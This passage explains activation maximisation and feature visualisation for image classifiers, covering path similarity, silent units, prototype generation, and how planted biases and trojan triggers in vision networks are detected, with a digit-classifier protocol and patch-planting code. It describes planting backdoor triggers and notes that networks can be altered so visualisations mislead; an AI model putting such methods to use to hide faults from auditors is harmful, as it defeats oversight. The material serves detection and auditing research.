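The ideal 7 loses nothing for its activation of 30, because that neuron ranks first for both images.

Two photographs of different things also have some activations in common, so Geirhos and colleagues rescaled the correlations:

path similarity = (r − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r is the correlation between synthetic images and photographs of the same class, r_same that between photographs of one class, and r_different that between photographs of different classes. If r is 0.42, r_same is 0.5 and r_different is 0.4, the path similarity is 0.2. A value of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

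They made ten synthetic images for each of ten random classes. Comparing all the photographs with each other would have taken about 1,800 years of computation, so they used a sample. In the first two thirds of the layers, path similarity was close to 0, and a synthetic crocodile was about as similar to real crocodiles as flowers or pizzas were. Similarity increased only in the last third, where some increase is expected because the search raises the score of the same class at the end of the network.

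This is good evidence that the network processes these synthetic images unusually, but "path" is too strong a word for what was measured. Rank correlation compares which neurons are active and doesn't trace how one neuron affects the next. A line drawing of a crocodile might also score near 0 in the early layers, because it lacks the colours and textures of a photograph, yet a network might still recognise it by its shape. The experiment also covered only one network, only its output classes and only one method of making the images.

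Another reason for caution is that some units, which Geirhos and colleagues call silent units, have an activation of zero for every photograph in the ImageNet training set. Between 2.3% and 4.4% of the units in three ResNets were silent, but only 11 units in GoogLeNet were. In ResNet-50, 156 entire channels were silent, yet activation maximisation produced images for them that looked no different from the images for active channels. Such an image correctly shows an input that would activate the channel, but the channel plays no part in classifying the training photographs.

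In the digit classifier, the hook can find silent channels by recording each channel's highest activation after ReLU over the training set. An active channel can still have no effect on the answer if the linear layer gives its 16 pooled activations weights of zero. Activation maximisation on a neuron never uses its outgoing connections, so the neuron's preferred input would look the same whatever those weights were and can't show what the neuron contributes to the answer.

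People can also alter a network deliberately so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on ordinary images barely changes.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even if none of these problems arises and the search finds the image that most strongly activates a neuron that matters, that image may reveal little about how the neuron responds to other images. Geirhos and colleagues prove this for a researcher who has only limited information.

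Let f be a function that takes an image of d pixels, each between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The researcher knows the images x_min and x_max that give the lowest and highest activations, and the activations themselves, f_min and f_max. This is more than activation maximisation normally provides, since a real search may end at a local optimum. The researcher may also know that f belongs to a certain class of functions, such as those a neural network can compute. A rule D uses this information to predict the activation D(x) for every image x.

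One possible rule ignores both images and always predicts the midpoint, (f_min + f_max)/2. Since every activation lies between the minimum and the maximum, this prediction is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule D and every function f in the class, the class contains a function f′ with the same x_min, x_max, f_min and f_max for which

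max over x of |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Two functions of a single pixel show why. Both can be built from one ReLU:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

| Ink x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| f₂(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have an activation of 0 for a blank pixel and 1 for full ink, which are their lowest and highest values. A researcher who receives these two images and activations can't tell the functions apart. Yet f₁ doesn't respond at all to half ink, while f₂ responds as strongly as it can. Any single prediction for x = 0.5 must be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The researcher can't even tell whether the activation is nearer to the minimum or the maximum. (Each function is flat over half its range, so several inputs tie for lowest or highest. A very slight slope there would remove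 the ties and hardly change the other values.)

These two functions never decrease as ink is added, so knowing that more ink never lowers the activation would not help, but knowing how steep the function can be might. If the activation can't change faster than the ink does, the only function that gets from 0 to 1 is f(x) = x, so the researcher can predict every value. If it can change twice as fast, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again.

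With more than one pixel, even a simple weighted sum can be impossible to predict. Take

g₁(x₁, x₂) = 0.99x₁ − 0.01x₂ + 0.01

g₂(x₁, x₂) = 0.01x₁ − 0.99x₂ + 0.99

Both g₁ and g₂ have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1). With ink in both pixels, g₁ gives 0.99 and g₂ gives 0.01. As in the earlier example with weights 3 and 0.01, the preferred input shows the sign of each weight but not its size. The theorem applies to someone who can't read the function's weights.

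The result also holds for networks trained to minimise a loss, but in this case its assumptions especially favour the sceptic. The training data can be chosen to suit the proof. A researcher who has the test set and knows that the network was trained on MNIST has information that the theorem leaves out. The theorem also counts only the largest error, so a rule that was right for every handwritten digit but badly wrong for one image of static would fail.

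For these reasons, the theorem doesn't contradict the human studies. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a person's way of reading the images may happen to suit a particular network's neurons, in which case that person would misread other neurons with the same preferred inputs. Nobody yet knows whether ordinary training tends to produce the neurons that people read correctly.

Simpler neurons may be easier to interpret. For 84 units of GoogLeNet, the researchers started a search from photographs that already activated the unit strongly and measured the angle between successive gradients. This angle would be zero for a unit that behaved like a weighted sum. Units with smaller angles at the start of the search were somewhat easier to interpret, with a correlation of −0.36 between angle and interpretability score. Over all 512 steps, the correlation was only −0.13 and not significant, and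 the researchers call the evidence very preliminary.

### Prototype Generation

Tagade and Rumbelow (2023), in *Prototype Generation*, reply to both the measurement and the theorem. On the theorem, they argue that testing a network on a collection of images offers no guarantee either, since two networks can give the same answers on every test image and differ on a later one. This is true, but a test set still lets us estimate the error rate on new images from the same source, and no similar calculation exists for a preferred input. For example, if a digit classifier misclassifies 1% of 10,000 random digits, we can expect an error rate close to 1% on further digits from the same source, with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

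Their answer to the low path similarity is a different way of making the images. They define a prototype as an input that maximises a class's logit while keeping the activations inside the network close to those of natural images. The method works as follows:

1. Start with random pixels and adjust them until the network considers all classes about equally likely.
2. Maximise the logit of the chosen class, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels.
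3. Rescale, rotate and shift the image at random during the search.

The search takes 512 steps with Adam and a step size of 0.05, and adjusts the pixels directly instead of Fourier coefficients. The objective does not compare the image's activations with those of photographs, but Tagade and Rumbelow made that comparison earlier, when choosing the random transformations. They tried 125 combinations on the "goldfish" class of ResNet-18 and kept the one whose image had activations that correlated best with the average for real goldfish. This combination scales the image by 0.7 to 1.3, rotates it by up to 180 degrees and shifts it by up to half its width. The choice was not critical, since the five best combinations had correlations between 0.560 and 0.564. Such large rotations would not suit a digit classifier, because an upside-down 6 looks like a 9.

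They then made prototypes for eleven other classes and compared them with the average activations of 100 photographs per class. The table shows the mean rank correlation across all layers:

| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

The prototypes resembled the class average more than the photographs did. Another measure, the sum of absolute differences between activations, gave a similar result in 55 of 67 layers of ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 layers of GoogLeNet. Three images made with Lucent, the version of the *Feature Visualization* recipe that Geirhos and colleagues used, had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.33 in ResNet-18, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for prototypes of the same three classes.

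Goldfish were not among the eleven classes, and the settings chosen on ResNet-18 also worked on GoogLeNet, so the high correlations are not just the result of choosing transformations that produce them. The correlations suggest that unusual activations come from particular recipes and that a search for a maximum can avoid them.

However, Tagade and Rumbelow compared each image with an average, whereas Geirhos and colleagues compared individual images with one another. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and one photograph gives them activations of 4 and 0 while another gives them 0 and 4. A prototype with activations of 2 and 2 matches the average exactly, while each photograph differs from the average by a total of 4. Yet neither photograph produces activations like the prototype's. An image can therefore be closer to the average than any photograph is, even if the network processes it differently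 from photographs. Repeating the comparison with individual photographs would show how much of the improvement remains.

Tagade and Rumbelow also used prototypes to predict mistakes. The prototype for "academic gown" in ResNet-18 prominently showed a light-skinned face, so they predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people. To test this, they collected 50 photographs each of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in gowns. The network was right for 72.5% of the lighter-skinned people, with an average probability of 0.62 for "academic gown", and for 60% of the darker-skinned people, with an average of 0.54. They report that lighter-skinned people are also over-represented in the ImageNet training photographs.

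The difference in accuracy is in the predicted direction, but it could easily be due to chance. With 50 photographs in each group, the difference has a standard error of about nine points, and the paper gives no significance test. The reported 72.5% also can't be right for exactly 50 photographs, since it would mean 36.25 correct answers.

The other prediction concerned mortarboards, the flat caps that graduates wear. The mortarboard prototype showed a much fainter face than the gown prototype, so Tagade and Rumbelow expected the network to mistake a mortarboard for a gown if the photograph also contained a face. After they excluded photographs with gowns, accuracy was 92.3% without a face and 70.5% with one, and the average probability of "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. This is a larger effect, and the errors were the kind they had predicted. But photographs of someone wearing a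 cap differ from photographs of a cap alone in other ways too. The cap is often smaller, and the person's shoulders may be visible. Covering only the face in the same photographs would show whether the face was responsible.

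## What an ideal image shows about a learned bias

When Tagade and Rumbelow used the face in a gown prototype to predict a network's mistakes, they were looking for a learned bias. A network has a learned bias if it systematically relies on a spurious cue or on an unrepresentative form of a class. A spurious cue is a pattern that goes with a class in the training data but doesn't define it. (The constant in a neuron's weighted sum, also called the bias, is unrelated.)

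Suppose the ideal 7 has a dark square in one corner. To conclude that the classifier has a learned bias towards the square, a researcher needs four premises:

| Premise | Test | Can ideal images alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The square recurs across starting points | Repeat the search from different images | Yes |
| It doesn't come from the prior or the optimiser | Change the prior, and repeat the search on an untrained network and on one trained without the cue | No |
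| Adding or removing it changes the output on real images | Edit real digits and compare the logits | No |
| It doesn't define the class | Ask someone who knows the task | No |

Even a genuine cue may not appear in every run. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) planted 2×2-pixel triggers in ten networks that classify traffic signs. For each network, it then searched from 50 starting points for a patch that would produce the planted error. Only some of the recovered patches resembled the planted trigger, although all were equally effective. Reporting the share of runs that contain a detail is therefore better than requiring the detail to appear in every run.

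The third premise matters most because it concerns how the network behaves on the images it is meant to classify. The edit should change as little else as possible. Pasting a similar square into a different corner is a useful comparison, since any unfamiliar mark might affect the classification.

The bar of a 7 would probably pass the first three tests, but relying on it is not a bias, because the bar is part of what makes the digit a 7. No calculation on the network can determine whether a feature is spurious. According to *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), separating class features from spurious ones in a preferred input takes common sense and familiarity with the subject. Some studies start from cases where people have already made that judgement. *DEXTER*, for example, generated images for 15 ImageNet classes whose five main features had all been labelled spurious. Such studies can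 show whether the images display a known bias, but not whether a person would notice an unknown one.

### A patch in the corner

Planting a cue in the images lets us calculate what a classifier should learn. Suppose a small dark patch appears in the corner of 90% of 7s and 10% of other digits. Let s be a score for the digit's shape. The score follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 1 for 7s and −1 for other digits. Suppose also that half of all images are 7s and, within each class, the patch is independent of the shape.

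The best possible classifier adds up the evidence from the two cues. By the earlier argument from Bayes' rule, the shape contributes 2s to the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of "7" divided by the probability of "not 7". The patch contributes ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.197 if it is present and ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.197 if it is absent:

log-odds of "7" = 2s ± ln 9

| Image | Shape score | Patch | Log-odds | Probability of "7" |
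|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 7 | 1 | Yes | 4.197 | 0.985 |
| Typical 7 | 1 | No | −0.197 | 0.45 |
| Typical other digit | −1 | Yes | 0.197 | 0.55 |
| Typical other digit | −1 | No | −4.197 | 0.015 |

The patch makes the classifier label a typical non-7 as a 7, and without it the classifier rejects a typical 7. Training worked as it should, since using the patch raises accuracy from 84% to 93% on images like those in the training set. An ordinary test set would therefore favour the biased classifier. On images without patches, its accuracy falls to 72%, because it misses more than half of the 7s.

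A heat map may not explain those errors. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained a network to recognise sheep from photographs with a patch planted in the corner, then applied a heat-map method called Grad-CAM to a test image that the network had misclassified. The network made the error because the image had no patch, but the map could not highlight a missing patch and mainly highlighted the sheep.

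Activation maximisation doesn't have this problem, because it can add ink to the corner. Let p be the darkness of the patch, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the log-odds change evenly between the two extremes:

log-odds of "7" = 2s + (2p − 1) · ln 9

The derivative with respect to p is 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39, regardless of the shape score. Every step of the search therefore darkens the patch until p reaches 1, so the ideal image of a 7 contains the dark patch.

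However, the ideal 7 doesn't show how much the patch matters. If the patch appeared on 55% of 7s and 45% of other digits, adding it would raise the log-odds by only 0.40, but a search without a penalty would still draw it at full strength. A 3×3 patch away from the edge of the image has an outline of 12, so the earlier total variation penalty, with its factor of 0.05, adds a penalty of 0.6. This is a rough threshold for how much a patch must raise the log-odds to appear in the image. The search would keep the strong cue, which raises them by 4.39, and drop the weak one.

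Even the strong cue need not change many answers. If shape alone gave 99% accuracy, as it roughly does for real digits, the two means would have to be at about ±2.33. For a typical non-7, shape would then contribute about −10.8 to the log-odds of being a 7, and the patch would raise the total only to −8.6. The classifier would still label almost every patched digit correctly, even though its ideal 7 would have a patch in the corner.

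### A protocol for the digit classifier

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added shortcuts to images from MNIST and three other datasets. They trained networks on these images, then tested them on one set with the same shortcuts and another without them. They also reconstructed images from the trained networks to find out what the networks had learned.

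For the small digit classifier, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Make two copies of the training set. In one, add a 3×3 patch to 90% of the 7s and 10% of the other digits. Leave the other copy unpatched as the control.
2. Train five networks on each copy, using the same settings but different random starting weights.
3. Search for the ideal 7 of each network from 20 starting images, with the same prior throughout. Record the average darkness of the nine patch pixels.
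4. Give the images to someone who doesn't know how each network was trained, and ask for a description of anything unusual.
5. Run the original test images through every network with and without the patch, and compare the log-odds of "7".
6. Repeat the fifth step with the patch in another corner.

The code below plants the patch and measures its effect:

```python
def add_patch(images):
    patched = images.clone()
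    patched[:, :, 2:5, 2:5] = 1.0            # 3×3 square of full ink
    return patched

def plant(images, labels):                   # once, before training
    share = torch.where(labels == 7, 0.9, 0.1)
    chosen = torch.rand(len(labels)) < share
    images = images.clone()
    images[chosen] = add_patch(images[chosen])
    return images

def log_odds_of_7(logits):
    others = logits[:, [0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9]]
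    return logits[:, 7] - others.logsumexp(dim=1)

with torch.no_grad():                        # original test images
    effect = (log_odds_of_7(net(add_patch(images)))
              - log_odds_of_7(net(images)))
```

The patch lies two pixels from the edge, so the random shifts in the earlier search can't push it out of the image. In the calculation above, its effect is 4.39 for every image. The effect is the same for MNIST, where only about a tenth of the images are 7s, because the share of 7s cancels when we subtract. In a trained network the effect may be larger or smaller, since the network only approximates the best classifier and the effect can vary from image to image.

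If the patch is dark in the ideal 7s of the patched networks and missing from those of the controls, the prior can't be responsible, since it was the same for both. The fifth step then shows whether the patch affects real digits.

The control networks could also produce ink in the corner. The corner is almost always blank in MNIST, so training hardly determines how a control network responds to ink there. Any such response would be accidental and should vary between the five networks. A stricter control could use a third copy of the training set, with the patch on 18% of the images in every class. The patch would then be as common overall as in the patched copy but would carry no information about the digit.

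### Cases with and without a follow-up test

The best-known example of a bias in preferred inputs comes from Mordvintsev and colleagues. Their network's images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

The prior probably didn't produce the arms, because it required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, which makes an image smoother but doesn't favour any particular object. Mordvintsev and colleagues didn't report a test on real photographs, though, and offered their explanation only as a possibility. Two simple checks would be counting the arms in the training photographs of dumbbells, and erasing the arms from some photographs to compare the logits.

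In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for images that would make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". They obtained only branches and trees, with no birds. They also tested the network on a real photograph of a bird on a branch. It described the photograph correctly, but its caption still mentioned a bird after they removed the bird with an image editor.

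This supports the third premise directly, because removing the bird, the object that should have mattered, didn't remove it from the caption. A branch also plainly doesn't define a bird. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the captioner had learned a strong correlation between birds and branches, but they can't tell whether it lies in the part of the network that processes images or the part that produces sentences. They show the edit for only one photograph, so the case doesn't establish how often the error occurs.

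In another case from the survey, the preferred inputs for a network that recognises activities in videos looked like unrelated frames of the same activity, such as a basketball game. This suggested that the network did not use the order of events. The images alone were weak evidence, since the generator had learned from still photographs and had not been trained to produce continuous motion. Nguyen and colleagues therefore shuffled the frames of real videos, and the network's outputs stayed mostly similar.

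As a demonstration, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network on photographs that they knew had their red, green and blue channels in the wrong order, as could happen through a programming error. The network's preferred inputs had the same wrong colours. Nguyen and colleagues point out that accuracy scores and heat maps might not reveal such an error. Because the wrong colours appear in every preferred input, a person only needs to know what colour things should be to notice them.

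The hackathon project *AutoAdminsteredAntidotes* is closer to the digit classifier. The participants added a watermark to some MNIST images, changed the labels of those images, and trained a small convolutional network on the result. To trace the watermark's path through the network, they combined feature maximisation with ablation, switching off parts of the network and measuring what changed. Ablation shows whether a neuron influences the network's answer, which the neuron's preferred input can't show. Having added the watermark themselves, the participants knew what to look for.

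### A network with a secret labelling rule

In 2023 a small team worked out the rule that the researcher Stephen Casper had used to relabel MNIST images as 0 or 1. Casper had trained a convolutional network on the relabelled images and published it as a challenge. The team had the images but not the new labels. They knew that the rule was simple and that the network's labels matched it for 95.58% of the test images, and they had one picture of a handwritten 1 as a hint.

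The solvers first used principal component analysis to plot the activations of the last hidden layer's 200 neurons in two dimensions. The points formed a V, with label 0 images near its corner and label 1 images further out along its two arms. The solvers then searched for images that maximised the difference between the two output logits, the equivalent of an ideal image for the class. They also searched for images that matched the directions of the arms, but the results of these searches weren't very clear.

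Activation maximisation on the 200 individual neurons was more informative. Many images showed either the shape of a 1 or its negative, with the stroke light where it should be dark. The neurons with a positive 1 mostly pointed along one arm, and those with a negative 1 along the other. This led the solvers to compare each digit with the hint and an inverted copy of it. By trial and error, they found that the network gave label 1 to images very similar to either the hint or its inverse, and label 0 to everything in between.

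Their version of the rule gave the same label as the network for 96.2% of the images, and Casper confirmed it. To test the mechanism, the team identified 48 neurons for the 1, 31 for its inverse and 121 that played no part. When they held the first group at its lowest activation, performance on images similar to a 1 fell to about chance, but performance on images similar to the inverse hardly changed. Holding the second group down had the opposite effect.

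The idea for the rule therefore came from feature visualisation, and other tests confirmed the rule. The image for the whole class may have been unhelpful because label 1 covers two opposite patterns, which a single image can't show well. The hint also made the problem easier. Without it, someone who saw only negative 1s among the neuron images might not have thought of comparing every digit with one particular handwritten 1.

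### How often people find planted cues

Successful cases don't show how many biases researchers miss. To measure this, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 known faults, called trojans, in a ResNet-50 for *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). Each trojan made a particular trigger produce a particular wrong class. They planted the trojans by retraining the network on ImageNet with some photographs altered or relabelled, about one in 3,000 for each patch or style trigger and one in 1,500 for each natural object trigger.

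| Trigger | Example | Success on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley makes any photograph a "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | The texture of elephant skin makes any photograph "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork makes any photograph a "cicada" | 31–43% |

For each of nine methods of generating images, 100 people studied ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best method, people chose correctly only 49% of the time. If people who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, only about 42% of the answers for that method came from recognising it, since 0.42 + 0.58/8 ≈ 0.49.

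The Fourier recipe from *Feature Visualization* was among the worst methods, while using a small network to compute each pixel from its coordinates was among the best, even though both maximised the same class logit. The choice of prior can therefore determine whether a person finds a bias that is known to be there. Images for the ten hidden neurons that most influenced the class were less useful than images for the class itself. Casper and colleagues think this is because several neurons together detect a trigger, while each one also responds to irrelevant things.

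Several of the other successful methods searched for a patch that caused the error when pasted into real photographs. This builds the third premise into the search, because a patch that works only on a blank background scores badly. None of the methods revealed the style triggers.

In the same study, the researchers tested 16 attribution methods, which produce heat maps, on images that already contained a patch trigger. This made the task much easier, but most of the methods still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

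Real biases may be harder to find than these results suggest. Casper and colleagues note that planted triggers tend to form unusually strong associations. Multiple-choice questions also list the right answer among the options, which doesn't happen in a real investigation. However, 12 triggers and one kind of survey are a narrow basis for rejecting a method.

A public competition continued this work, as Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report. One entry beat the 49% record. The competitors also had to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, by any means they liked:

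| Entry | How it works | Triggers identified |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Finds real image patches that fool the network | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Maximises a class output with weak priors | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Optimises a patch, describes it in words and redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Ranks words by how sensitive the class is to them | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Trains a generator to draw patches that fool the network | 4 of 4 |

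These results are better than those of the first study, and the competitors had no list of options to choose from. But they were specialists who knew that each of four named classes had a trigger. With only four triggers, the difference between three and four could also be luck.

Both entries that identified all four triggers compared the faulty network with a clean one. TextCAVs looked for words that affected the faulty network but not an ordinary ImageNet network, and RFLA-Gen2 used differences between the two networks' predictions. This is the same idea as the unpatched control. Someone examining a network from elsewhere may not have a clean version, but could use another network trained for the same task instead.

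FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patch triggers, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that it struggled with the other types, especially style triggers.

### Cues that only some training images contain

Most trojans cause an obvious error when the trigger appears. A spurious cue can be subtler, because it usually agrees with the correct answer. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, planted such a cue by printing the number of the correct class in the bottom right corner of training photographs. They trained four networks this way, with the number on 100%, 50%, 30% or 10% of the images. They also trained six networks with planted triggers and 12 normal networks that differed only in their random seeds.

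Their form of feature visualisation was the caricature, an image optimised to produce an exaggerated version of the activations that a given photograph produces in one layer. A program compared the caricatures from each suspect network with those from the normal networks:

anomaly score = average distance to the normal networks' images / average distance among the normal networks' images

A score of 1.5 would mean that the suspect network's images differ from normal networks' images 1.5 times as much as normal networks' images differ from each other. A network counted as detected only if it scored higher than every normal network.

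Caricatures detected all six networks with triggers but only one of the four with printed numbers. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method, detected all four networks with printed numbers but only one of the six with triggers, so neither method could replace the other.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the scores could separate images that contained the cue from images that didn't, using a measure on which 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. For the printed numbers, caricatures from seven layers of four networks gave 28 results, and 25 of them were between 40% and 60%.

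The study's results apply less to ideal images than to caricatures. A caricature starts from the activations for a particular photograph, and the 50 photographs used for detection were ordinary test images without printed numbers. An image that maximises a class logit does not start from a photograph and could contain the number. The comparison was also automatic, so a person might have noticed a small digit in the corner that barely changed the overall distance. The anomaly score would still be easy to add to the protocol above, using the ideal 7s of the control networks as the normal images.

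### Searching hidden neurons for unusual ones

A person can inspect the ideal images of ten digits, but not those of thousands of hidden neurons. In *DORA*, Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to choose which neurons to inspect. They reasoned that a neuron that detects something foreign to the task, such as a watermark, should respond to preferred inputs differently from its neighbours.

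For each pair of neurons, the method generates preferred inputs for both and records how strongly each neuron responds to each set. Suppose neuron A's images give activations of 10 for A and 8 for B, while B's images give 6 for A and 9 for B. The distance between the neurons depends on the cosine of the angle between the lists (10, 8) and (6, 9):

distance = √((1 − cosine) / 2)

The cosine is 0.95, so the distance is about 0.15. If neither neuron responded to the other's images, the lists would be (10, 0) and (0, 9), the cosine would be 0 and the distance 0.71. A standard outlier detector then picks out neurons far from the rest.

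To test the method, Bykov and colleagues trained one network on 200 classes of small photographs and the ten MNIST digits. They checked whether outlier detectors could find the ten digit outputs from the distances alone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five detectors averaged 0.89 with synthetic images, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary correlation computed from real images. White digits on black are very unlike photographs, so finding their outputs is easier than finding a subtle cue.

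In three widely used ImageNet networks, the method revealed hidden neurons that appeared to detect Chinese and Latin text, probably because of watermarks in the training photographs. A related version, which uses real images instead of synthetic ones, gave a small distance between the "broom" and "safe" logits of a ResNet-18. The photographs that strongly activated both logits had only watermarks in common. Erasing the watermarks and measuring the logits again would test whether the watermarks caused the strong activations.

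Synthetic images are more useful than photographs when the available photographs don't contain the cue. Bykov and colleagues give the example of a neuron in CLIP that responds to *Star Wars*. ImageNet has no pictures from the films, so the ImageNet images that activate the neuron most strongly are misleading, while the synthetic image shows the *Star Wars* theme.

### False alarms and misses

An outlier neuron is not necessarily a fault. Bykov and colleagues found that some outliers had learned legitimate concepts that no other neuron in the layer shared. In a digit classifier, a channel that detects the crossbar of a 7 could be an outlier simply because no other digit has one.

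A detail can also change the network's answers without being a cue from the training data. The traffic-sign study found four to six groups of effective patches for each network, although it had planted only one trigger. A researcher who recovered one of the others would have found a real weakness, but would be wrong to conclude that the patch had appeared in the training images. To establish that a patch appeared there, the researcher would have to search the training set.

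Editing real images can also suggest a bias that isn't there. If the logit for "dumbbell" falls when a grey rectangle covers an arm in a photograph, the cause may be the rectangle itself rather than the missing arm. Covering an equal area of background in the same photograph gives a fairer comparison. The risk of error also grows with the number of details examined, so it is safer to choose the detail using one set of images and test it on another.

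When an ideal image fails to show a cue, it is often because stronger features crowd the cue out. In the competition, Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to hide the triggers behind the natural features of the class. They switched to an objective based on cosine similarity and added a diversity term, but the tendency was still visible.

The earlier linear case shows how this can happen, because a fixed norm makes each pixel's brightness proportional to its weight. If the corner patch adds 4.39 to the log-odds through nine equally weighted pixels, each has a weight of about 0.49. If the pixels of the main stroke have weights of 2, the patch is about a quarter as bright as the stroke and easy to overlook. If the fixed norm is replaced by a limit that keeps each pixel between 0 and 1, the patch appears at full brightness.

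Other biases add nothing visible to the ideal image. If a network recognises plain 7s but often rejects 7s with a crossbar, its ideal 7 may be an ordinary plain 7. A researcher would find the fault only by comparing the error rates for the two forms.

A cue that counts against a class is equally hard to see in an ideal image. Suppose a smudge in the margin makes the classifier reject a 7. The ideal 7 then has a clean margin, just as a real 7 does. Starting from a real 7 and minimising the logit for "7", with a limit on how much the image may change, could make the smudge appear.
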